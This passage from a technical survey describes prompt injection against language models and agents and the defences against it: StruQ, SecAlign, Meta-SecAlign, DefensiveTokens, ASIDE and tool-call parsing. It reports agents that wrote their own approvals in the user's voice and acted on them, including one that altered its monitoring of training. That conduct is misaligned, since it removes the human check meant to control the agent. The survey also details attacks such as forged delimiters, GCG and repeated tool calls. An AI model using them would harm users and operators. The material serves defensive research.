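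Adding sentences to a prompt changes its meaning as well as its length, so the researchers tested the effect of distance alone in two ways. In one test, they put meaningless filler tokens before the task. In the other, they left the text unchanged but altered its position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both tests, the further the task appeared to be from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction, because it had learned to give system authority to whatever came first.

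Role probes suggest that a model these researchers didn't train uses the same shortcut. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b represents unmarked text at the very start of a sequence almost entirely as system text. A real, correctly marked system message scored only 5% as system text when it began at the hundredth token.

### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues argue that training examples can remove each shortcut only after someone has found it. They propose making the difference between roles easier to learn by leaving a gap in the position IDs. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. Their method gives it position k + 1 + d and continues numbering from there. For example, if the system message ends at position 8 and d is 512, the user's message starts at position 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the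 same, and fine-tuning lets the model adapt to the gap.

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that also adjusts the vectors of the role markers. All three used the original training data, without swapped examples. The attacks come from two online games in which players try to trick a model. The figures are the percentages of attacks that each model handled correctly.

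| Model | Attack set | Ordinary | Adjusted markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gandalf, summarise | 90 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gandalf, ignore | 86 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | TensorTrust, extract the prompt | 33 | 35 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | TensorTrust, gain access | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gandalf, summarise | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gandalf, ignore | 100 | 100 | 100 |
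| Gemma-2-9B | TensorTrust, extract the prompt | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TensorTrust, gain access | 37 | 37 | 50 |

Adjusting the markers improved results by at most 5 points. The gap helped much more against attempts to extract the prompt, but it slightly worsened one result, and at least half of the attempts to gain access still succeeded. When the training data included swapped examples, the models with a gap also did better than the others on tasks preceded by general sentences. The gap had little effect on ordinary use. On harmless password checks, Llama scored 96% or 97% with it and 98% without.

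A position gap has two advantages over a marker. The server assigns the position numbers, so an outsider can't forge them by typing, and the numbers affect every token of a message, not just those at the edges. But the researchers tested only two roles, with one message each. An agent's sequence switches between roles many times, and the paper doesn't show how well a model would work with a gap at each switch.

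### Style against reserved tokens

Ye and colleagues found that style can override markers. This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that, on three of four model families, a forged template gets most of its effect from reserved tokens. If models ignored markers and relied on style, it shouldn't matter how the tokenizer encodes a forged marker.

Part of the difference may come from the models. Ye and colleagues' role probes and Zhan and colleagues' fixed-character comparison used different models, and Qwen3 is the only family in both. The results roughly agree in that family, since Qwen3-8B was the model that responded mostly to the text of the markers. Neither study ran the fixed-character comparison on the gpt-oss models, or the role probes on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS.

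The two studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues asked whether genuine markers still determine the role a model perceives when the text is written in another role's style, and they relied mainly on probe scores. Zhan and colleagues asked how much more effective a forged marker is when it is a reserved token, and they counted tool calls. They placed the forged markers directly around the attacker's instruction, where a marker may have far more influence than one at the start of a long conversation. The instruction had the same wording in every version they compared, so the difference they found doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

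The 212 role claims can't separate the effect of the characters from the effect of the tokens, because changing the text around a command changes both. One of the highest-scoring versions seems to use gpt-oss's own marker spellings, which a default tokenizer would turn into reserved tokens.

Both studies support the view that a model estimates roles from several cues, including wording, stated roles, position and reserved tokens, and that models weigh these cues differently. On Llama-3.1, identical characters were far more effective as reserved tokens than as ordinary text, so Ye and colleagues' claim that sounding like a role is indistinguishable, to a model, from being in it can't be true of that model in general. Injections with plain labels still succeeded about half the time on the same model, so keeping reserved tokens away from outsiders doesn't make a model read roles correctly. Running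 role probes on Zhan and colleagues' prompts would show whether the reserved tokens change the perceived role or affect behaviour in some other way.

### Models that take their own text for the user's

Role errors can also occur without an attacker. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent listed five typos. It then wrote that the typos were intentional and should stay, added a request to deploy the article, and published it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that he had written the message. In another session, the agent asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for flights and then answered its own question in the user's voice.

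On the forum LessWrong, Young reported similar behaviour from Claude Code while it was monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, the agent wrote messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them, sometimes by changing how it monitored the training. Young saw this with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Another user replied with a case in which the agent asked whether it should commit some changes and then wrote its own approval. When the user interrupted, the agent agreed that the message wasn't his and disregarded it.

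Ye and colleagues treat cases like these as role confusion and warn that an agent could produce the approval that was supposed to keep a person in control. But the reports don't show that the markers were correct. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, first blamed the program around the model, which might have labelled the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model would have read the role correctly from a wrong marker. He became less sure after readers described similar problems with other interfaces and models, often in conversations that had nearly reached the maximum length.

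The token sequence from one of these sessions could show which explanation is correct. If the invented approval sits between user markers that the program added, the program made the mistake. If it sits inside the assistant's message, the boundary was correct and the model misread the role. The screenshots users have posted show only the text of the conversation, without the markers.

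## Training and redesigning models to respect the boundary

A model can misread a role even when the markers are correct, so developers have also tried to change the model itself. *StruQ* combines a program that makes the boundary exact with training that teaches the model to ignore instructions on the data side. Later methods mostly keep the program's part as it is and change the training data or how the input represents the boundary.

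### Training on injected examples

StruQ's program puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate sections. It writes the section headings with five new reserved tokens, which replace the hash marks, the colon and the words "instruction", "input" and "response" used in an older text format. The program deletes any text in the data that spells out one of these tokens, along with any double hash mark. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the two halves of another.

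The training data starts as an ordinary collection of records, each with an instruction, often some data, and a good response. The researchers insert the instruction from one record into the data of another. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, a follow-up to StruQ, give an example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Please generate a python function for the provided task. |
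| Data | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Desired response | Code that tests whether a number is prime |
| Undesired response | No, dinosaurs are extinct. |

StruQ uses only the first three rows. If x is the whole prompt and y_w is the desired response, training minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x),

which makes the code more likely. The injected question is harmless on purpose. It comes from the same collection as the real instructions, so the model can't recognise it by its subject or style and has to rely on where it appears.

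Up to a quarter of the records contain a plain injection like this one. Up to another quarter contain a fake response and fake headings before the injected instruction, to imitate a finished exchange. The rest stay unchanged, so that the model also trains on ordinary tasks.

The researchers trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B this way and attacked them on 208 tasks from AlpacaFarm, a set of test instructions. Each injection was an instruction to print one fixed word. The table shows attack success rates for the strongest attack written by hand and two automated ones.

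| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged response and headings | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

In TAP, a second model writes injections and improves them over about 100 queries. GCG uses the target model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the injection work, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The search takes about 256,000 queries per case.

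StruQ had little effect on the quality of the models' answers. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to those of an older reference model 67.6% of the time with StruQ and 67.2% without it. For Mistral, the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. When the prompt contained a warning instead, the forged response still succeeded against Llama 83% of the time.

TAP's results suggest that the training missed injections related to the task. The injections in the training data were unrelated to the task around them, but 68% of those that TAP generated against the StruQ models were closely related to it. For example, if the task was to give directions to Hollywood, the injection asked the model to print the word as a sign of arrival.

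The reserved tokens seem to have contributed less to security than the filter and the training. When the researchers kept both but went back to typed headings, the best attack with real or slightly altered headings succeeded 1% of the time, the same as with reserved tokens. The usefulness score fell slightly, to 66.0%.

### Teaching the model what to avoid

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues blame the remaining weakness on StruQ's objective. A model can write an enormous number of different responses, so making one of them more likely has little effect on any particular other one, including the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore also uses the last row of the example. It trains the model to prefer y_w to the undesired response y_l by minimising

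L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The formula, known as direct preference optimisation, compares how much more or less likely each response has become since training began.

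At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then leaves the code for prime numbers as likely as before and lowers the log-probability of the answer about dinosaurs by 20, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the undesired responses to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

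The researchers tested StruQ and SecAlign on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, using the same injection, the request for one fixed word. Against StruQ, the strongest automated attack succeeded 27% of the time on Mistral and 45% on Llama. Against SecAlign, it succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral and 8% on Llama. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and the models' general answers were as good as before. The researchers took this as a hint that models secure against prompt injection may be possible.

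Some of the loss in usefulness appeared only with larger models and longer tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, and the share of ordinary agent tasks the model completed on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

They attributed the failure to another shortcut based on position. SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, which was also the end of the prompt, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. In an agent's first prompt, the system message contains instructions too, and the user's request comes last. A model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty reply when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

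Meta-SecAlign changes the training data in two ways. First, it puts the injection before the data in 45% of the records and after it in another 45%, while the remaining 10% contain fake responses. Second, it takes the desired and undesired responses from the model itself, before this training, because the answers in the old dataset came from a much weaker model. Using the model's own responses also means that the training doesn't have to teach a new writing style. When the responses came from GPT-5, a stronger model with a different style, attacks on InjecAgent succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% with the model's own responses.

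| Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, GCG on AlpacaFarm | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SEP hides an unrelated instruction in the data of an ordinary task, and WASP tests agents that use websites. SecAlign's 0% attack success on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it resists attacks, since an agent that completes 6% of its tasks rarely does anything an attacker could use. The undefended Llama often repeated tool calls or failed to write any that a program could run. Training happened to fix both problems, so the rise to 84.5% isn't a normal benefit of the defence. On Qwen3.6-27B, attack success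 on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

A model could score well on these tests by ignoring everything that looks like an instruction, which would make it useless for editing a manual. Chen and colleagues therefore asked the 70B model to rewrite commands without carrying them out. It succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training.

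Meta-SecAlign assumes that the application labels every input correctly and that outside text can't break out of its own message. An encoder that tracks where text came from can keep real message markers out of outside text, but the default tokenizers for open-weight models don't do this.

### Ranking more than two roles

StruQ and SecAlign separate text into only two categories, instructions and data. In the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, system messages rank above user messages, and user messages rank above tool outputs. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. *StruQ* describes the hierarchy as a generalisation of its own approach. The hierarchy's training against injection doesn't use undesired responses, so its learning signal is closer to StruQ's than to SecAlign's.

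OpenAI has not published an implementation of the hierarchy, so outsiders can test only the finished models. In the *SecAlign* experiments, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which reportedly uses the hierarchy, by placing injections in the output of a dummy tool. A simple request to ignore earlier instructions worked 1% of the time. The researchers couldn't run attacks that need the model's weights.

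Resisting one simple attack is weak evidence that a model can resist prompt injection. In the *Meta-SecAlign* experiments, which also put injections in the tool role, attacks on the larger GPT-4o succeeded 20.4% of the time on AgentDojo and 22.7% on InjecAgent. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much the instruction hierarchy reduces the model's usefulness, because that would require comparing it with the same model trained without the hierarchy.

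### Five vectors before the prompt

All of these methods change the model's weights, so every developer who uses the model gets the same balance of security and usefulness. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the weights fixed. They put five extra vectors before the prompt and train only those, about 20,000 numbers for a typical model, using StruQ's objective and training data. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave the vectors out and use the original model.

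The vectors work somewhat like a warning at the start of the prompt, except that no text could produce them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values in a normal token's vector add up to about 34, compared with more than 4,300 for one of the new vectors. Their position matters too. When the researchers trained five vectors for the end of the prompt instead, the model's usefulness score fell from 28.5% to 5.1%.

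The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On TaskTracker, a set of about 31,000 hand-written attacks, the average attack success rate fell from about 27% to 0.24%. On InjecAgent, it fell from about 27% to 5%, although attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded 15.8% of the time. The average usefulness score barely changed.

GCG was much more successful. The attacker knew the five vectors and accounted for them. The same paper also ran GCG on versions of StruQ and SecAlign that train a small set of added weights.

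| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 94.7% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 96.2% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.2% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 65.4% | 64.9% | 73.6% |

SecAlign almost stops GCG on the two Llama models but hardly hinders it on Falcon3. The training settings came from earlier work on other models and may not have suited Falcon3 and Qwen2.5. Even so, the figures of 1% and 8% in the original SecAlign paper come from only two models, so we can't tell from them how well the method works in general.

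### Marking every token of the data

A model trained in any of these ways still has to infer from the markers which tokens are data, because a word such as "open" starts as the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or on a web page. Two other methods change that vector, so each token carries its role from the first layer onwards. The application labels which segments are data, so an outsider can't change a token's role by typing.

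Instructional segment embedding (ISE), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns one vector for each kind of segment and adds it to the vector of every token in that segment. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. For example, if a data token has the two-dimensional vector (3, 1) and ISE has learned the offset (1, −2) for data, ISE changes the token's vector to (4, −1), while a counterclockwise rotation changes it to (−1, 3).

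| Version of the token | Vector |
|---|---|
| In an instruction | (3, 1) |
| In data, with ISE | (3, 1) + (1, −2) = (4, −1) |
| In data, with ASIDE | (−1, 3) |

ASIDE rotates a vector by 90 degrees using the rule (x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁), which preserves its length. For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and the two are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so ASIDE applies the rule to each successive pair. The rule has no learned parameters, whereas ISE has to learn its offset.

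Neither method attaches a separate label. In two dimensions, (−1, 3) might also be another word's ordinary vector, and the model couldn't tell the two apart. With thousands of dimensions this overlap is very unlikely, but the model still has to learn what the different directions mean.

Zverev and colleagues trained three versions of each of six models on ordinary instructions, with no injections in the training data. The standard version had reserved tokens around each section and a prompt that explained them. One of the others added ISE and the other added ASIDE. The table gives the average attack success rate across the six models, calculated from the results for each model. BIPIA hides instructions in code or in texts such as emails, and the other two rows use StruQ's hand-written attacks.

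| Attack set | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.4% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| StruQ attacks, after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The averages combine very different results. When the injection came after the data, ASIDE reduced attack success from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama-3.1-8B.

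ASIDE changed scores on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, by less than 3 points for every model. The rate at which models carry out the instructions in SEP, a second measure of usefulness, fell by about 7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 for Mistral-7B. The researchers suspect the drop for Mistral comes from an unreliable measure.

### Whether a separate representation makes a secure boundary

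The case for these designs is that a model can't keep instructions and data apart if it represents both the same way. Zverev and colleagues tested this in a way that role probes alone can't, and found good evidence that the representation matters. In 1,000 SEP cases, they gave an ASIDE model the injected words with the unrotated vectors it uses for instructions. They changed nothing else, and the model carried out the injection almost twice as often.

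But a clear difference in the vectors doesn't make a model treat the text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer with either ISE or ASIDE, yet ISE barely reduced attacks. The difference may also have to last through later layers. The classifier's accuracy later fell to roughly the standard model's level with ISE, but stayed higher throughout with ASIDE. ASIDE models also didn't simply learn to undo the rotation.

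In a forged-response attack, the injected text contains a fake answer followed by an instruction. ASIDE rotates the vector of every word in both, but on Llama-3.1-8B, with the injection both before and after the data, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 85% against the standard model. On Mistral-7B, it succeeded about 24% of the time with ASIDE and 2% without. The rotation marks which words are data, but it doesn't stop those words from influencing what the model writes next.

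Training on injected examples might teach the model to use the rotation more reliably. Zverev and colleagues left such examples out to isolate the effect of the design, and they suggest combining this training with ASIDE. They tested only single exchanges with two roles, and because their attacks were fixed, the results don't measure how well ASIDE resists an attacker who studies the model first.

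### Attackers who study the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published at USENIX Security 2026, found that adaptive attackers can get past defences that look strong against fixed attacks. In a revised version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues accept that this applies to their own model. They list search-based attacks, attacks learned by trial and error, and GCG among those that still work, and they conclude that prompt injection is not solved. The original SecAlign paper, by several of the same authors, was more hopeful.

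The revision also cites *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* by Jia and colleagues (2026) for the use of fake delimiters. Chen and colleagues included fake delimiters in their own tests, so their low attack success rates on fixed attacks cover simple forgeries.

Several of the same researchers have since tried to train against stronger attacks. SecPO uses adversarial training, and the defended Qwen3.6-27B that wrote an extra program because of instructions in a README file came from that work. SecOPD is meant for models that reason before they answer, whereas Meta-SecAlign trained Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning turned off. Images are another weakness, since an adaptive attack that hides its instruction in a picture succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B.

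### Comparing results for current models

Published figures for commercial models seem to conflict because the tests allowed attackers to do different things. The table combines the *Meta-SecAlign* tests with the agent-swarm tests of Gemini 4 Argon, the most recent model here.

| Model | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Fixed injections, AgentDojo | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | Fixed injections with six ways of strengthening them, SEP | 52.6% |
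| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed injections, AgentDojo | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed injections with six ways of strengthening them, SEP | 74.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Fixed injections, AgentDojo | 1.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | GCG with access to the weights, AlpacaFarm | 47.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive search, 150 queries | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive search, full budget | 34% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, resist nearly all the AgentDojo attacks but follow most of the injections in SEP. This is likely because most SEP injections are harmless, such as a request to name the main use of a bed, and the companies may have trained their models mainly against harmful actions. A company may also run other defences around its model, so the scores don't measure training alone.

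The 13% for Gemini 4 Argon and the 0.2% for GPT-5 don't show which model is more secure, because the tests differed. Attackers could learn from each failure against Argon, but nobody revised the AgentDojo injections after GPT-5 resisted them.

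## When programs parse what a model writes

Training affects what a model writes, but an agent's actions also depend on how a program reads that text. The runtime, which carries out tool calls, has to find each call in the model's output. Because the runtime is a program, it can use an exact rule to find calls. However, the model only usually follows the format it learned. It can also make formatting mistakes, stop halfway through a call, or copy call-like text from a document.

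### How a runtime recognises a call

The simplest runtime searches the model's reply for a pattern, such as a JSON object with one field for a tool's name and another for its arguments. *PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes a system of language models that sets up and runs heat-flow simulations. The system needs this kind of search because its Qwen2.5-Coder models write tool calls as JSON in the ordinary text of their replies. The runtime then treats any matching text as a call, even if that text serves another purpose in the reply.

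Many models begin a tool call with a reserved token. A model that is only explaining the format can write the same marker in ordinary tokens, and a runtime that checks token IDs can distinguish the two. If the runtime converts the tokens to text before searching for the marker, it can no longer do so.

Commercial APIs usually return tool calls in a separate field from the text of the reply. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, used OpenAI's Responses API to record GPT-5.5's calls and prompted open models for a JSON object between tags. An application that reads a separate field doesn't have to search the text for calls. But the model still generates a single sequence of tokens, so some program has already searched that sequence to fill in the field. Leaving this search to the provider is usually an improvement, since the provider knows the model's format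 better than the application's developers do.

Constrained decoding restricts what a model can write as it generates text. At each step, a program rules out every token that couldn't continue a valid reply, and the model chooses among the rest. If the available tools are called "search" and "open", the model can't write any other name where the tool's name belongs.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) gives the rules for one such server. A reply is free text followed by any number of calls. The free text cannot contain the opening tag of a call, and an argument cannot contain the tag that closes it. Where the format allows only one continuation, the server inserts the tokens itself. These inserted tokens make up 20% to 30% of the tokens in a call.

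Under these rules, every opening tag begins a call, so calls are easy to find but impossible to quote. If a user asks what a tool call looks like and the model starts its example with the real tag, the server will make it finish a real call to one of the available tools. Similarly, an argument can't contain the closing tag, so the agent couldn't save a file that included it. The format has no way to escape these tags, so it works only if the data never contains them.

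| Method | What counts as a call | What happens if the model quotes a call |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Any text of the right shape | The runtime may run it |
| Reserved token | A particular token number | Nothing runs, if the model spells the marker in subwords and the runtime checks token numbers |
| Separate field | Whatever an earlier program put in the field | It depends on that program |
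| Constrained decoding | Everything from the opening tag onwards | The quotation becomes a real call |

### When the model repeats someone else's call

Philosophers distinguish between using a sentence and mentioning it. A person who reads an order aloud from a history book isn't giving the order. A runtime can't tell a quoted call from a real one if both consist of the same characters.

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, tested this by asking a model to repeat text in the form of a tool call. The model repeated it, and the runtime ran the tool with the arguments the user had written. The researchers reproduced the behaviour in six agent frameworks: LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, AutoGen, Strands and CrewAI.

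The one published transcript comes from LangGraph running Llama-3.1-8B with two dummy tools. The model first declined the request but included the text of the call in its refusal, and LangGraph found no call in that longer reply. On the next attempt, the model produced only the call, and LangGraph ran it. After the tool returned its result, the model declined again. Someone who saw only the model's prose would have read two refusals, with no sign that a tool had run.

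The separate field gave no protection here. LangGraph received the call as structured data alongside empty text, presumably because the program serving the model had already parsed the model's output as a call.

One transcript from a small model can't show how often this happens, and the paper reports no success rates. The user also typed the text directly, so the test doesn't show how easily a web page could make a model repeat a call. It isn't clear that the runtime misread anything. The model had a list of tools and wrote a correctly formed call to one of them, and a better parser wouldn't have helped because nothing in that output could show whether the model was quoting. A check between parsing the call and running it might have helped, and the researchers reported to LangGraph's maintainers that it was missing.

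### Repairing malformed calls

PDE-Agents has to work with several families of models, so its parser makes four attempts to find a call in a reply:

1. It tries to read the whole reply as JSON.
2. It looks for JSON inside a fenced block, the layout that models use for code.
3. It takes the first passage between curly brackets.
4. It assumes that the JSON was cut off, adds the missing closing brackets, and falls back on text patterns if that fails.

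These repairs let a model wrap its call in a friendly sentence, or omit the last bracket, without stopping the simulation. Adhikari and colleagues report that 97.8% of 1,369 simulation runs succeeded, 85.4% of them without a retry. They don't report how often each attempt was needed, so these figures don't show how much the repairs contributed.

Even a small rate of formatting errors matters in a long task. *ToolSpec* (2026), a paper on generating tool calls faster, found that Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models follow the required format more than 99% of the time. If the rate were exactly 99% and errors were independent, the chance of at least one malformed call in 50 would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A runtime that stopped at the first malformed call would not finish many long tasks.

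But each attempt after the first accepts text that may not have been intended as a call. Explanations often put examples in fenced blocks, where the second attempt would find them. The third would extract a call from the middle of a refusal that LangGraph did not act on in the published transcript. The paper doesn't describe any further check for distinguishing examples from requests.

PDE-Agents also repairs the arguments that Qwen3-Coder-Next sometimes encodes twice, which give the tool a string containing JSON instead of a JSON object. A helper function detects such strings and decodes them, repeatedly if necessary. This is reasonable when the tool needs an object, but it would be a mistake for a tool that saves notes, because a user may want to save a piece of JSON as plain text. Guessing whether a netstring holds plain data or more netstrings carries the same risk.

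### A stream cut inside the number 12

Suppose the model requests a simulation that lasts 12 seconds, and the runtime receives the arguments piece by piece. The full text is `{"seconds": 12}`, but the connection breaks inside the number, which leaves

`{"seconds": 1`

A strict parser, like the first attempt in PDE-Agents, rejects this because the closing bracket is missing. The fourth attempt would add the bracket and return a valid request for one second. The model did not make that request, and the repaired object contains no sign of the error.

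Numbers are especially vulnerable because JSON gives them no closing mark. A string ends with a quotation mark, so a parser can detect an unfinished one. A number ends only when another character follows it, so if 12 is cut off after its first digit, the parser sees 1, which is also a complete number. A repair program could discard the last value whenever it might be unfinished, but the tool would then receive no duration and might use its default, which could be just as wrong.

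Later checks may not catch the error. PDE-Agents checks each simulation against nine rules before running it, and one of them flags any simulation shorter than five time steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a one-second simulation has ten steps and passes.

Constrained decoding can hide the same problem. If a reply reaches its token limit during a call, the server described earlier still closes the call. The call is therefore always well formed, but its last argument, such as a file path or a message to a customer, may stop in the middle. The server can detect when it has closed a call early, so it should report this.

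Partial parsing is useful for showing a call on the screen as it arrives. Briefly displaying 1 before 12 is harmless, but running a tool on the partial result is dangerous.

### What the JSON standard leaves open

The strict parser and the repair program read the same bytes differently, which is a parser disagreement. In HTTP request smuggling, the disagreement arises because programs find the end of a message in different ways. With JSON, two programs can find the same end, accept the whole message, and still extract different values.

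The current JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017), recommends that names within an object be unique but doesn't forbid repeated names, whose results are unpredictable. If a call to book a room gives the field "hour" twice, first as 9 and then as 17, many parsers keep only the 17, some report an error, and others return both values. The standard also defines an object as an unordered collection, so a parser that keeps the last value relies on an order that has no meaning in JSON.

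In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013), who first specified JSON, proposed a firmer rule that parsers should reject repeated names, and that any parser that doesn't must keep the last value. Under this rule, one program might refuse a call that another accepts, but two programs couldn't accept it with different hours. A refused call is inconvenient, but it is worse if one program approves a booking for 9 and another makes it for 17. The 2017 standard didn't adopt the rule.

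Large numbers cause a similar problem. The standard lets each parser set its own limits on the size and precision of numbers. Many programs store every number as a double, a 64-bit format with 53 binary digits of precision. A double can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but between 2^53 and 2^54 it can represent only the even ones. The number 2^53 + 1 therefore lies halfway between two doubles, and the usual rounding rule chooses the lower one:

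| Reader | Value of 9007199254740993 |
|---|---|
| Reads whole numbers exactly | 9007199254740993 |
| Stores numbers as doubles | 9007199254740992 |

If this number identifies a customer record, the two programs will open different records. Neither will report an error, because both values are whole numbers, as the tool's description requires. The rounding error can grow with the size of the number. Just above 10^18, neighbouring doubles are 128 apart, so a 19-digit identifier in that range can be wrong by as much as 64.

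A stricter version of JSON called I-JSON addresses both problems. It forbids repeated names and advises senders against numbers that need more range or precision than a double provides. A sender can write a long identifier as a string so that every parser preserves all its digits.

The standard also lets parsers accept extensions, such as comments or an extra comma at the end of a list, which raises the same problem as Postel's principle.

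### What a valid schema establishes

A tool usually comes with a schema that lists each argument's name and type and whether it is required. A program can check exactly whether a call matches the schema, but this check doesn't show where the values came from or whether they are safe to use. The call that Llama-3.1-8B repeated for the LangGraph user matched its schema.

In the same paper, Ananto and colleagues tested how tools handle arguments that fit a tool's schema but not its stated purpose. They fuzzed tools from 273 MCP servers, meaning they ran them on many automatically generated inputs. According to its description, one tool returned a picture of the web page at a given address. Its schema required only a string, and the server checked only that the string was a valid address, so the tool also accepted addresses of files on the server's disk and returned pictures of their contents.

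After checking the results by hand, the researchers counted 253 bugs in 118 of the servers. The largest groups were these:

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| The tool returns its input without escaping it | 115 |
| The tool reads or writes files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| A line break in an argument creates a false entry in a log | 58 |
| All other types | 16 |

The log bugs are failures to escape a separator, the line break between entries. Such failures and the tools that return unescaped input make up 173 of the 253 bugs. Many of the 173 do harm only if another program, such as a browser, later interprets the text.

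The researchers called the tools directly, without a model, so their results show that many tools would accept a bad argument, but not how often an attacker could get a model to write one. Only about 1,500 of the servers' 3,405 tools ran in each full test.

A narrower schema can prevent some of these problems. If a tool may use only three folders, its schema can list their names, and any other folder will fail the check. The check still can't establish which of the three the user wanted. It also can't show who chose the value, because an argument copied from a stranger's web page has the same type as one the user typed. To establish the source, the system needs a record kept outside the call, and perhaps a signature.

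### Parsing each call once

A runtime can remove most of these ambiguities by reading each call strictly and reading it only once:

1. Wait until the call is complete. Reject it if the connection broke, the model reached its token limit, or the marker that ends a call is missing.
2. Reject anything that two parsers might read differently, including repeated names, numbers too large for a double, and extensions to JSON.
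3. Parse the text once into an object in memory. If a tool expects JSON text inside an argument, parse that at the same time.
4. Check the object against the tool's schema and keep only the fields that the schema declares.
5. Use this object to approve the call, record it in the log and run the tool. Don't pass the original text on.

The last step matters most when separate programs approve and run the calls. If both parse the original text, they may read it differently, and the call that runs may not be the one that was approved. If the approving program passes on the object it has checked, the model's text isn't parsed again. When the tool runs on another machine, the program has to turn the object back into text, but the new text contains each name only once and no undeclared fields. Large numbers could still change when the other machine parses that text, so the runtime has to reject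 them beforehand or require them as strings.

A checking program may ignore a field it doesn't recognize, while the tool behind it recognizes the field and acts on it. Dropping undeclared fields prevents this.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that most pairs of parsers they compared disagree on some inputs. They stopped every attack they built by parsing once, keeping only declared fields, and passing on the parsed object.

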